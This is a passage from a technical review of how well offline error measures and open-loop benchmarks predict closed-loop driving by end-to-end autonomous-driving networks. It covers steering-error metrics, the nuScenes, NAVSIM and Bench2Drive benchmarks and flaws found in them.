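Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks to drive through towns in the CARLA simulator, among other cars and pedestrians. The networks learned from an automated expert that knew the map and the exact position of every road user. It drove at a steady 35 km/h and slowed for turns. The car had three cameras, one facing forwards and the others turned 30 degrees to the left and right. In a tenth of the data, the researchers added brief pushes on the steering, called action noise, so that the recordings also showed the expert getting back on course.

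Each network received an image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left at the next intersection", and returned a steering angle. The expert's rules still controlled the throttle and brake while a network steered, so the experiment cannot show whether a network would have stopped for a pedestrian. The networks differed in depth, training method and amount of training data, which ranged from 0.2 to 80 hours. The researchers tested each network at 11 points during training, which gives up to 495 versions.

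Each online test consisted of 25 trips to a set destination, and the main measure was the success rate, the share of trips completed. The researchers ran it in Town 1, where they had collected the training data, and in Town 2, which was new to the networks, in soft rain at sunset. The offline tests used expert driving from the same two settings.

### Six measures of steering error

They compared six offline measures with the success rate. Two were the usual mean squared error (MSE) and mean absolute error (MAE). In the other four, θᵢ is the expert's steering angle on frame i, θ̂ᵢ is the network's and vᵢ is the car's speed.

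- Speed-weighted error is the average of vᵢ|θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ|, because a wrong angle carries a fast car further off course.
- Cumulative error adds up vᵢ(θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ) over several consecutive frames before taking the absolute value. Errors to the left and right cancel, but a steady bias to one side does not.
- Quantised classification error sorts every angle into left, straight or right, using a fixed limit σ on each side of zero. It is the share of frames on which the network and the expert fall into different classes.
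- Thresholded relative error (TRE) is the share of frames on which |θ̂ᵢ − θᵢ| ≥ α|θᵢ|. With α at 0.1, the network has to be within 10% of the expert's angle.

The table shows how strongly some of these measures correlated with the success rate in Town 2. The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, and at either extreme the points on a graph fall on a straight line. Larger errors went with fewer completed trips, which makes r negative, but the table leaves out the sign. The last column, ½ + arcsin(r)/π, is the chance that the better-scoring of two randomly chosen networks is also the better driver, if both measures follow bell curves.

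| Offline measure | Recordings used | Size of r | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Forward camera | 0.39 | 63% |
| Squared error | With action noise | 0.54 | 68% |
| Squared error | Three cameras | 0.77 | 78% |
| Absolute error | Forward camera | 0.61 | 71% |
| Quantised error | Forward camera | 0.65 | 73% |
| Thresholded relative error | Forward camera | 0.64 | 72% |

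Squared error on ordinary recordings ranks the pairs only slightly better than guessing, which would get half of them right. Action noise and side cameras help because they add views from a car that has drifted slightly off course. The side cameras made a bigger difference than any change to the error formula.

It is less obvious why absolute error does better than squared error, which gives more weight to large mistakes. One possible reason is that some large mistakes are harmless. For example, a network that starts a turn a fraction of a second late has a large error for several frames but may still get round the corner.

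Weighting errors by speed and adding them up over time did not improve the correlation, which surprised the researchers. The cumulative measure should at least catch the steady drift that MSE misses. However, the expert slowed down for turns, so both speed-based measures give turns less weight, even though steering errors may matter most there.

### Why only the better half counts

To focus on networks that perform well, Codevilla and colleagues calculated each correlation after discarding the half of the networks that did worst on the offline measure. This is sensible, because rejecting a network after 2,000 training steps doesn't require a careful test. But narrowing the range of errors usually weakens a correlation, so 0.39 probably understates how well squared error separates decent networks from hopeless ones. The discarded half also depends on the measure, so the rows of the table may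 not describe the same networks.

The success rate is also an imperfect measure of driving. Its correlation with the distance driven between infractions, such as collisions or driving on the pavement, was 0.77. With three cameras, squared error was about as closely related to the success rate. The distance between infractions had a correlation of only 0.44 with the average share of the route completed, so two online measures can disagree about which network drives better.

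### Equal errors and very different driving

A correlation across a group of networks may not show how much two of them differ. The next table shows three networks from the same study.

| Training | MSE, Town 1 | Trips completed, Town 1 | MSE, Town 2 | Trips completed, Town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward camera only, no action noise | 0.0007 | 84% | 0.0066 | 4% |
| Balanced steering angles | 0.0011 | 92% | 0.0066 | 56% |
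| Same as the row above, without balancing | 0.0012 | 88% | 0.0065 | 36% |

The first two networks had the same squared error in Town 2, but one completed 1 of 25 trips and the other completed 14. That gap is far too large to be due to chance. Balancing gives each training batch equal numbers of examples from eight ranges of steering angle, so the network trains on many more turns than it would in ordinary driving. Balancing raised the success rate in Town 2 from 36% to 56% and left the squared error almost unchanged.

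The researchers examined another pair of networks with similar prediction errors. One crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. Their steering graphs looked much alike, apart from one large, brief error by the first network during a turn. Such an error barely changes an average over thousands of frames.

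Engineers often use offline error to choose between training methods, so Codevilla and colleagues also tested how well it identifies the best driver. They compared the options for six aspects of training in each town. The network with the lowest squared error was the best driver in 6 of the 12 comparisons, and the one with the lowest TRE was the best in 10. Picking at random would be right in nearly 5 on average, because some comparisons have only two options and some have ties. Some of the best drivers also won by only one trip out of 25.

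TRE is useful for ranking networks, but its value is a poor measure of safety. By this measure, every network in that comparison was wrong on at least 89% of frames, including one that completed 96% of its trips in Town 1. On a straight road the expert's angle is close to zero, so a tolerance of 10% of that angle allows almost no error.

### The Udacity networks in PreScan

Ul Haq and colleagues tested whether a network that passes offline tests also passes when it drives. They used the three Udacity networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, in the PreScan simulator. Each scenario combines 32 settings, such as the type of road, the weather and whether there are buildings. Ninety scenarios were enough to cover every pair of values.

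In the offline test, the simulator supplied images along the road and calculated the correct steering from the road's path. The limits were an average steering error of 0.1 (2.5 degrees) offline and a distance of about a metre from the lane centre online (0.7 on a scale where 1 means 1.5 metres or more).

| Network | Passed both | Failed only online | Failed only offline | Failed both | Tests disagree |
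|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 46% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60% |

In almost all of the disagreements, the network passed offline but failed when driving in the simulator. In the two exceptions, the car stayed within the limit only because the road was short. The rank correlation between average error and lane departure was below 0.5 for all three networks.

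Across the three networks, the cars failed 83% of the 270 drives. They failed 97% of drives after an offline failure (74 of 76) and 77% after an offline pass (150 of 194). An offline pass was therefore hardly any reassurance. An offline failure was a real warning, but weaker than it looks from the 97% failure rate, since about 63 of those 76 drives would have failed if the two tests had been unrelated.

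The offline limit partly explains the disagreement, because the researchers based it on a drift lasting 2.7 seconds, and many drives last much longer. Over 30 seconds at 30 km/h, a steady error of 0.23 degrees in the car's direction moves it a metre sideways unless the network steers back. Ul Haq and colleagues say that halving the limit to 0.05 changes the counts but leaves many disagreements.

The percentages also depend on the choice of scenarios. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier version of the experiment, with 50 random scenarios and the same limits. The offline and simulator results disagreed in 44% of scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. Chauffeur failed offline in nearly half of those scenarios but in only a sixth of the 90 used in the later version, which is why its disagreement rate almost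 doubled. In both versions, the networks passed the offline test much more often than the simulated drive.

### Looking for conditions where the tests agree

Online tests are slow, so it helps to know in advance which scenarios don't need one. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for scenario settings that predict whether offline and online tests will agree. One machine-learning method picked out the settings that seemed to matter for each network, and another turned them into rules. The researchers then simulated more scenarios for each rule until they knew its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points. Including these, the project used more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation.

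No rule predicted agreement between the two tests with more than 71% accuracy. The best one applied to Chauffeur on straight roads with paved surroundings, and it had looked 90% accurate before the extra scenarios were added. The rules also differed between networks. On curved roads, the tests disagreed 95% of the time for Autumn but agreed slightly more than half the time for Chauffeur, which steers badly on curves in both tests.

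Ul Haq and colleagues' table suggests that offline results could somewhat reduce the online testing needed, although the researchers conclude that they can't. A tester who skipped the online drive whenever a network had failed offline would have avoided 76 of the 270 drives and wrongly rejected two. It would be more useful to find a condition under which an offline pass can be trusted. These rules don't identify one, because they also count a failure in both tests as agreement.

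### How closely simulated images match real ones

All of this assumes that the networks respond to simulated images much as they do to real ones. To check, Ul Haq and colleagues generated 100 sunny scenarios and matched 92 of them to stretches of the Udacity test video with similar steering angles. They compared each network's average error on the simulated scenarios with its average error on the matching video.

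| Network | Average difference in error | Average error on the whole real video | Scenarios with a difference below 2.5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0.7° | 0.85° | 95.6% |
| Chauffeur | 2.0° | 1.4° | 66.3% |
| Komanda | 0.6° | 1.0° | 96.7% |

Ul Haq and colleagues accept simulated images as a reliable substitute because every average difference is below 2.5 degrees. That limit is very lenient for networks whose usual error is about 1 degree. Chauffeur's average difference was larger than its whole error on the real video, and wherever its difference exceeded the limit, its error was higher on the simulated images. Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that Chauffeur had become too attuned to the texture of real images, so some of its failures in PreScan may be due to the simulated images. This doesn't explain why the offline and online tests disagreed, since both used simulated images.

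The matching was also loose, because two stretches of road can need the same steering but look very different. To address this, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) used CycleGAN in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* to translate 7,906 real images from a model car into the style of its simulator. When they matched sequences by steering angle, as in the original study, Autumn's errors on real and simulated images had clearly different distributions in 30 of 31 cases. For networks trained on real images, the difference after translation was negligible in 55% of sequences for Autumn and 77% for Chauffeur.

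However, Autumn did worse with translated images by the original 2.5-degree standard, which only 39% of sequences met, compared with 74% under the old matching. The reported averages are also puzzling. A version of Autumn trained on simulated images had an average difference of 0.01, but nearly a third of its sequences had a difference of 0.1 or more. That is possible only if positive and negative differences cancelled out in the average.

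### A replication that found agreement

By then, there was considerable scepticism about offline tests. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) describes them as ineffective in production, because engineers cannot trace how small errors lead to a failure. But Stocco and colleagues repeated the comparison and found that the two kinds of test mostly agreed.

They had two further objections to the original design. The simulator's autopilot and the network take different paths, so the images with known correct steering are not the ones the network receives just before it fails. Averaging the error over the whole scenario also mixes the moments before a failure with a long stretch of normal driving. For example, a network that is wrong by 10 degrees for 3 seconds and by half a degree for the other 27 has an average error of 1.45 degrees, which would pass comfortably.

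Stocco and colleagues used a Donkey Car, a radio-controlled car, on an 11-metre printed track, and simulated copies of both. They trained two new versions each of Autumn and Chauffeur, one on real images and one on simulated images. These appear to be simpler than the Udacity originals, since their descriptions include neither Autumn's motion input nor Chauffeur's memory. All four networks could drive laps without leaving the track.

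The researchers caused failures by corrupting the camera images with noise, blur, artificial weather and other effects while the car was driving. They tested each of the four networks with 18 kinds of corruption, and all 72 laps ended off the road. They then took the 63 frames from the last 3 seconds before each failure. For each frame, they found the most similar-looking training image from the same part of the track and used its steering angle as the correct answer.

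Measured this way, the average error was usually above 0.1 before a failure and below 0.1 in normal driving, on both the physical and the simulated car. The errors built up in most sequences leading to a failure. Stocco and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier result.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks. Their test uses images from the network's own drive, so nobody can run it until the car has left the road. The result shows that a failing network makes large errors shortly before it fails. Ul Haq and colleagues wanted to know whether images collected without the network could reveal the failure beforehand, which is the purpose of an offline test.

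The type of failure also makes agreement likely. A network that drives well until its camera image suddenly fills with noise will probably make large errors at once, whereas the cars in PreScan could drift out of their lanes through errors too small to fail the offline test. The evidence from normal driving is limited because the 18 failure-free scenarios for each network come from a single lap. A lap takes about 8 seconds at top speed, so if each of these scenarios was also 3 seconds long, they must have overlapped heavily.

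### Giving more weight to uncertain frames

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) also used CARLA, but with newer networks and harder routes. They tested 82 versions of TransFuser, a system that usually combines a camera with a lidar and controls speed as well as steering, on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. Their main online measure was CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of each route completed by a penalty for infractions and averages the result over all routes. A car that completes 80% of a route and has its score halved for a collision gets 40%.

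The earlier measures did worse here. TRE had a correlation of 0.56 with the driving score, compared with 0.64 with the success rate in the first study, and the correlation for quantised error fell from 0.65 to 0.22. Aich and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the original tests, which they say ignored collisions and infractions. Those tests did include moving traffic and record infractions, though the networks controlled only the steering.

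The quantised measure may have collapsed for a simpler reason. Aich and colleagues set the threshold between "straight" and "turning" at 0.5, the middle of their steering range. If that range runs from −1 to 1, any angle below half the maximum counts as straight, and the measure misses most steering errors.

They propose giving more weight to frames on which the network is unsure of itself. To measure this, they use dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons. They run the network several times on the same frame, each time with different neurons off, and calculate the variance uᵢ of its outputs. If the outputs vary widely, the frame is probably unlike most of the training data. The uncertainty-weighted error is

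UWE = Σₜ βₜ × average over all frames of (uᵢ^γ × Lₜ,ᵢ)

where Lₜ,ᵢ is the error on frame i according to measure t, such as absolute or squared error. The number γ sets how much the uncertainty matters, and βₜ sets the share of each measure. With γ at 1, an error at a confusing junction with a variance of 0.25 counts 25 times as much as an equal error on a clear road with a variance of 0.01.

This measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, 0.08 higher than the best earlier measure. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the variance came from several separately trained networks instead of dropout. With 82 networks, a true correlation of 0.69 could by chance be measured as anything from about 0.56 to 0.79, so a lead of 0.08 is not conclusive. Aich and colleagues also tuned the βₜ weights and don't describe checking the result on separate networks. If they tuned the weights on the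 same 82, the reported correlation is somewhat too high.

To get a wide range of driving ability, they made some networks worse by leaving dropout on during driving. Dropout could increase a network's variance and worsen its driving at the same time, which would produce a correlation even if the measure couldn't identify difficult frames. But one of their checks largely rules this out. When they used the uncertainty weights from a single network for all the others, the correlation was 0.67 or 0.73, depending on how long that network had trained.

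That check also suggests a method that takes less work. If one network's weights work for all the others, the measure mainly picks out difficult frames, and a developer could mark those frames once and reuse them.

Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison with small robot vehicles. On short courses with traffic lights and mechanical toys crossing the road, the uncertainty-weighted error correlated most strongly with every online measure. On a longer outdoor route with uneven ground and pedestrians, it predicted the success rate best, but plain absolute error predicted the driving score better. They call the work preliminary and say it still needs testing on full-sized cars.

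### What offline tests are still good for

The four groups disagree about how much an offline test can reveal, but all of them found problems with a plain average of the error over ordinary driving. Their improvements all give more weight to situations where a mistake matters and which are missing from most of a normal recording, such as views from off the road's centre, the seconds before a failure or frames that confuse the network.

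A developer can therefore learn more from a recording by scoring its difficult parts separately. Codevilla and colleagues did this with three networks and 1,816 real dashboard videos. Each network had to choose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right. The worst and best networks were 78.0% and 83.3% accurate overall, but 32.4% and 50.7% accurate in turns. None of the networks drove a car, so it is unknown whether the one that did best in turns would also drive best.

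Offline tests remain a quick way to reject a bad network. Stocco and colleagues compare them to unit tests, which check one part of a program. Offline tests can reveal a badly chosen training setting or too few training examples of some kind before anyone connects the network to a car.

An offline test may be enough for some systems. Ul Haq and colleagues give the example of a network that only warns the driver. Its mistakes don't compound because they don't move the car. But the average error could still be misleading, because a warning system that is right on nearly every frame may miss the few seconds when the car is leaving its lane.

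## Trajectory benchmarks for current end-to-end planners

Most of the networks discussed so far output a steering angle for the present moment. Current end-to-end networks usually output a path, given as a list of points the car should reach over the next three to five seconds. A separate controller then turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Testers can check more in a path than in a single angle, such as whether the path leaves the road or crosses the place where another car is about to be.

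### Distance from the human path

A common offline test of such paths uses nuScenes, whose roughly 1,000 recorded scenes come mainly from Boston and Singapore. A planner typically predicts six points, half a second apart. The main score is the L2 error, the average distance in metres between those points and the positions of the human driver's car at the same times:

L2 error = (1/n) Σ √((x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² + (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²)

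Here (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the human-driven car's position at point i, (x̂ᵢ, ŷᵢ) is its predicted position and n is the number of points. The second score is the collision rate. To compute it, the software places a box the size of the car at each predicted point and checks whether it overlaps a recorded vehicle or pedestrian.

Researchers have not always calculated these scores the same way. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) notes that the official code for ST-P3 and VAD, two well-known planners, differs from the code for a third, UniAD. A "three-second error" can mean either the average error over three seconds or the error at the three-second point. If a path is off by 0.2 metres at the first of six points and by another 0.2 metres at each later one, the average is 0.7 metres, but the error at the three-second point is 1.2 metres.

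*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that the collision rate includes false collisions caused by the software's map of occupied space. The map usually divides the ground into squares half a metre wide. At that resolution, about 2% of the human drivers' own paths counted as collisions, although nobody had hit anything. By comparison, VAD's published collision rate was 0.14%.

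### Planning without camera images

Zhai and colleagues also built a planner called AD-MLP that receives no images. Its input is 21 numbers: the car's position and heading at four recent moments, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. AD-MLP has about 283,000 adjustable parameters, slightly more than PilotNet. Its average L2 error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, which uses cameras. Its collision rate, 0.19%, was slightly higher than VAD's, but the difference is only two or three of the 4,819 test samples.

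One objection is that the recent positions come from a human driver, so they may reveal part of the answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, therefore removed them from the input. Their version, Ego-MLP, receives only the command and the "ego status", which is the car's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle. They used the same code to score Ego-MLP and versions of UniAD and VAD with and without ego status. They also added a third score, the share of planned paths that hit a kerb or other road boundary.

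| Planner | Average L2 error | Collision rate | Road-boundary collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP (no images) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD without ego status | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD with ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD without ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD with ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
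| VAD with ego status and blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |

Continuing straight ahead gave a smaller L2 error than either camera-based planner did without ego status. Replacing every image with a blank one raised VAD's error by only 9 centimetres. Halving the speed given to VAD, with the images intact, raised its error to 3.19 metres.

Part of the reason is that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where carrying on as before is nearly always right. The speed and acceleration also contain information about the road, because they come from a human driver who could see it. If a driver going at 10 metres per second is braking at 2 metres per second squared for a red light, the car will cover 21 metres in the next three seconds instead of 30. A network can calculate that from the speed and acceleration without any image of the light. If the network were driving, it would have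 no human braking to extrapolate from.

The command also reveals information about the path that the network has to predict. It is usually "turn left" if the human-driven car moved more than two metres to the left over the next three seconds. Adding the command cut AD-MLP's error from 0.35 to 0.29 metres. The camera-based planners also receive it.

Ego-MLP's planned paths hit road boundaries more often than those of either version of UniAD. But a low boundary collision rate is also easy to get. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed reading to zero, it planned to stay almost still, and its rate fell to 1.23%. UniAD's optional step, which moves the planned path away from other road users, lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised boundary collisions from 1.72% to 7.83%.

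Averaging over so much straight driving can also hide improvements. When Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner to recognise the road map as well, its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, but its overall rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%. Turns make up only 13% of the test data, so they have little effect on the overall rate.

Zhai and colleagues call AD-MLP an impractical toy that could not drive in the real world. *DriveE2E* (2025) supports this with a more varied set of scenes recreated in a simulator. AD-MLP had the largest offline error of the five planners tested and completed only 1% of its drives successfully. The paper concludes that offline errors are still informative when the recorded driving is difficult enough, but that closed-loop tests remain essential.

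### NAVSIM plays out one plan

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a test that scores the consequences of a path instead of its distance from the human one. It uses real recordings, with about 103,000 samples for training and 12,000 for testing. *BLUE* (2026), which describes a planner tested on it, sets out the procedure:

1. The planner receives the sensor data and a navigation goal for one moment and plans a path for the next four seconds.
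2. A standard controller steers a simplified model of a car along that path, with ten updates a second. The planner gets no new images and cannot revise the path.
3. The other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the simulated car does.
4. The software checks the resulting drive against a set of rules.

The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

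NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. A violation of either normally makes the whole score zero. TTC (time to collision) checks that the car never comes too close to hitting something, C measures comfort, and EP (ego progress) compares the distance covered with an estimate of how far the car could safely have gone.

Suppose a planned path is safe and comfortable but makes only 80% of the possible progress. Its score is

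1 × 1 × (5×1 + 2×1 + 5×0.8) / 12 = 11/12 = 0.917

The next table compares this path with three others. All of the values are made up.

| Path | NC | DAC | TTC | C | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, slightly slow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.917 |
| Full progress, too close to the car ahead | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.583 |
| Cuts across the pavement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Safe, hardly moves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.625 |

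The formula heavily penalises cutting across the pavement, although the L2 error might be only a few tens of centimetres. But a car that hardly moves still scores 0.625, which is higher than the score of one that keeps up with traffic and follows too closely.

### The second stage in NAVSIM v2

NAVSIM v2, which comes from *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), extends both the score and the procedure. The extended score, EPDMS, also requires the car to drive in the right direction and obey traffic lights:

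EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

DDC and TLC are the two new requirements, LK is lane keeping, and HC and EC are two measures of comfort. If the human driver broke a rule in the same situation, the planner loses no points for breaking it too. Progress now makes up 31% of the weighted average, down from 42%, so the hypothetical car that hardly moves would score 0.72 if it were perfect on every other measure.

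The new procedure, pseudo-simulation, has two stages. The first resembles the original NAVSIM test. In the second, the planner must plan again from synthetic images of situations that could follow from its first plan, including some in which the car is out of position. This tests whether the planner can recover from a mistake, which the original test could not measure. But each plan still runs to the end without revision. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) uses both current test sets, the ordinary navtest and the harder navhard.

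### Full driving in Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive tests planners in a fully closed loop in the CARLA simulator. Its 220 short routes cover 44 kinds of difficult situation, and the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. Its main measure is CARLA's driving score, which Aich and colleagues also used. The score for each route is the share completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The success rate is the share of routes completed without any infraction.

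*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of these rules. The older version also multiplies the score by 0.7 if the planner drives too slowly. The standard Bench2Drive version reports speed separately and allows more time. The planner Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 under the older rules and 73.86 under the standard ones, so a table that mixes the two can easily rank planners in the wrong order.

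Closed-loop testing takes hours per planner, and repeating it with a different random seed can change the driving score by about 5 points. Another weakness is that CARLA's images come from a game engine. Neural-rendering simulators are meant to fix this by building scenes from real recordings.

### Does a good NAVSIM score predict good driving?

Wang and colleagues collected published results to find out, much as earlier researchers had correlated steering errors with driving performance. Eight of the 15 planners they started with had all the scores they needed.

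| Planner | No collisions (NC) | Progress (EP) | NAVSIM score (PDMS) | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
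| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation between PDMS and the driving score was 0.90, and PDMS put 25 of the 28 pairs of planners in the same order as the driving score. Among the components, progress (EP) had the highest correlation with driving (0.83), followed by staying on the drivable area (DAC, 0.71), time to collision (0.59) and avoiding collisions (NC, 0.45). Multiplying NC, DAC and EP together worked as well as the full formula. Comfort added nothing because every planner scored at least 99.9.

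For the plain L2 error, the paper uses a separate group of seven planners and reports a correlation of −0.36 with the driving score, but the figures in its table give −0.14. With so few planners, neither correlation is evidence of a real relationship.

The high correlation of 0.90 is based on only eight planners. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98, and the gap between progress and collision avoidance could be due to chance. The result also depends heavily on the weakest planners, and the correlation is only 0.60 among the five with the highest PDMS. SafeDrive and SparseDriveV2 are 0.4 points apart on NAVSIM but 22 points apart in Bench2Drive.

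Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's poor result to excessive caution, which they say led to penalties for slow driving, but their own data don't fit this explanation. The driving scores in the table follow the standard Bench2Drive rules, which exclude those penalties. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both drove better.

Later results weaken the correlation further. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a July 2026 survey by Yang, Wang and colleagues, lists three more planners with both scores. EvaDrive scores 94.9 on NAVSIM and 64.96 on Bench2Drive, DriveDPO scores 90.0 and 62.02, and AutoVLA scores 89.1 and 78.84. Adding them to the original eight lowers the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.63. The survey doesn't say whether all three used the standard rules or the same version of the network in both tests, so 0.63 is approximate.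 But EvaDrive has the highest NAVSIM score of the eleven and ranks only seventh on Bench2Drive.

The two scores for a planner probably don't come from the same trained network. NAVSIM uses real photographs and Bench2Drive uses CARLA's images, and researchers usually train a separate copy for each. The correlation is therefore better evidence of whether a good design does well in both settings than of whether a particular network will drive safely. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research showing that closed-loop failures fall predictably as offline error falls within one family of designs, but not across different families.

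### Letting NAVSIM's planners drive

*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of separate copies by making networks trained for NAVSIM drive through 421 NAVSIM scenes rebuilt in another simulator, MetaDrive. Each planner drove for eight seconds and made a new plan every half second, while the other traffic repeated its recorded movements. The final score is the share of the route completed multiplied by the average of the NAVSIM v2 rule scores, excluding progress.

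| Driver | BridgeSim score |
|---|---|
| Human (recorded) | 91.1 |
| openpilot | 64.8 |
| RAP | 52.1 |
| DiffusionDrive | 43.3 |
| DrivoR | 42.8 |
| TransFuser | 41.5 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 29.8 |
| LEAD | 26.3 |

Every planner in the table except openpilot was trained on NAVSIM. Zhao and colleagues identify two reasons for the low scores. The first is that the simulator's images look different from the training photographs. To isolate this effect, they changed only the images in an offline test, and the planned paths became much less accurate. A learned correction to the networks' internal representation of the scene recovered most of the lost accuracy.

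They consider the second reason more fundamental. Offline training rewards a good four-second path as a whole, but a car on the road follows only the first part of each path before planning again, so the training does nothing to stop errors compounding from one plan to the next. Zhao and colleagues compared offline scores with driving scores on drives of 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds, and the correlation fell sharply once the drive was longer than the plan.

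DiffusionDriveV2 is the most worrying case. Its developers trained DiffusionDrive further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the network for high offline scores. The new version does better than the original on NAVSIM but worse in BridgeSim, where it scored 29.8 compared with 43.3. It still scored lower when the surrounding cars reacted to it, at 31.9 compared with 45.3. Both versions receive the same simulated images, so unfamiliar images alone are unlikely to explain the difference, unless the extra training made the network more sensitive to them.

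Zhao and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require retraining the planner. It corrects the image features, chooses among several candidate paths by checking each one against the driving rules, and keeps the previous plan unless a new one is better. This raised RAP's score from 52.1 to 80.9 and DiffusionDriveV2's from 29.8 to 61.5. The checker relies on an accurate map and the speeds of the surrounding vehicles, and its rules are nearly the same as those behind the final score. The gain therefore shows that the planners often propose a better path than the one they choose, but the checker that finds it has far more information about the scene than a camera-based planner. The remedy also lowered one of RAP's two comfort scores from 92.8 to 46.2.

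### Faults in the closed-loop test

BridgeSim and the correlation study both treat closed-loop driving as the standard that offline scores should predict. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined Bench2Drive itself and found faults in its steering, the directions it gives and the way it measures comfort. The October 2026 paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

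The most serious fault is in the default controller, which turns a planned path into steering. It calculates one angle towards a point on the planner's path and another towards a target point on the official route, and it uses the second whenever it is smaller or the car is far off its path. In some scenarios, this replaced the planner's steering on more than half of the frames. The controller can therefore correct the car's drift itself, which removes the compounding error that a closed-loop test is supposed to reveal. It can also cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

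Aghajanzadeh and colleagues turned the replacement off and tested two planners, UniAD and VAD, on a ten-route version of the benchmark. They then corrected the target points too. These were typically about 5 metres ahead of the car in the training data, but in the test they were about 65 metres ahead for UniAD and 17 metres for VAD. For comparison, they added a car that uses no sensor data, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the target points.

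| Driver | Default test | Planner's own steering | Own steering and corrected target points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 | 26.1 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 | 59.3 |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.6 | not tested | not tested |

UniAD's score fell by nearly two-thirds, while VAD's did not fall. In the default test, neither scored more than 5 points above a car with no sensor input, which repeats the AD-MLP result in a closed loop. Ten routes are too few to show that all three perform equally well, but UniAD's drop is far larger than the usual variation between runs.

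The paper concludes that UniAD's standing in Bench2Drive is largely an artefact of the test, but results from the full benchmark suggest a smaller effect. With both corrections, UniAD scored 37.6 on all 220 routes, compared with the published 45.8, and VAD scored 46.2, compared with 42.4. The two planners swap places, but UniAD keeps about four-fifths of its score. UniAD also remains last among the eight planners in Wang and colleagues' study, so the corrections do not change the study's rank correlation. Of the eight models in *Comfortably Stuck*, only UniAD and VAD use the default controller. The paper did not check the other six for badly placed target points.

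Bench2Drive's comfort score divides a drive into one-second pieces and counts a piece as comfortable if the car's acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within fixed limits. But the code calculates jerk as if the simulator recorded 10 frames a second when it records 20, which doubles the result. It also compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which makes the rates about 57 times too large. As a result, almost any movement fails, while each second the car is stationary counts as comfortable.

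Across the eight models, the correlation between comfort and time spent standing still was 0.97. Correcting the calculations lowered it to 0.66. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then scored comfort over equal distances instead of equal times, and the correlation fell to 0.06. Under the old measure, models that drove better seemed to give a much less comfortable ride, with a correlation of −0.73. With the new measure and an adjustment for speed, no clear relationship between driving quality and comfort remained. Comfort is not part of the driving score, so these errors do not affect the Bench2Drive results above.

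### Recent scores and the case for cheap tests

The table gives the best scores in the 2026 papers discussed here, which may not be the highest anywhere.

| Test | Best score | Planner | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 (PDMS) | 94.9 | EvaDrive | Yang and colleagues, July 2026 |
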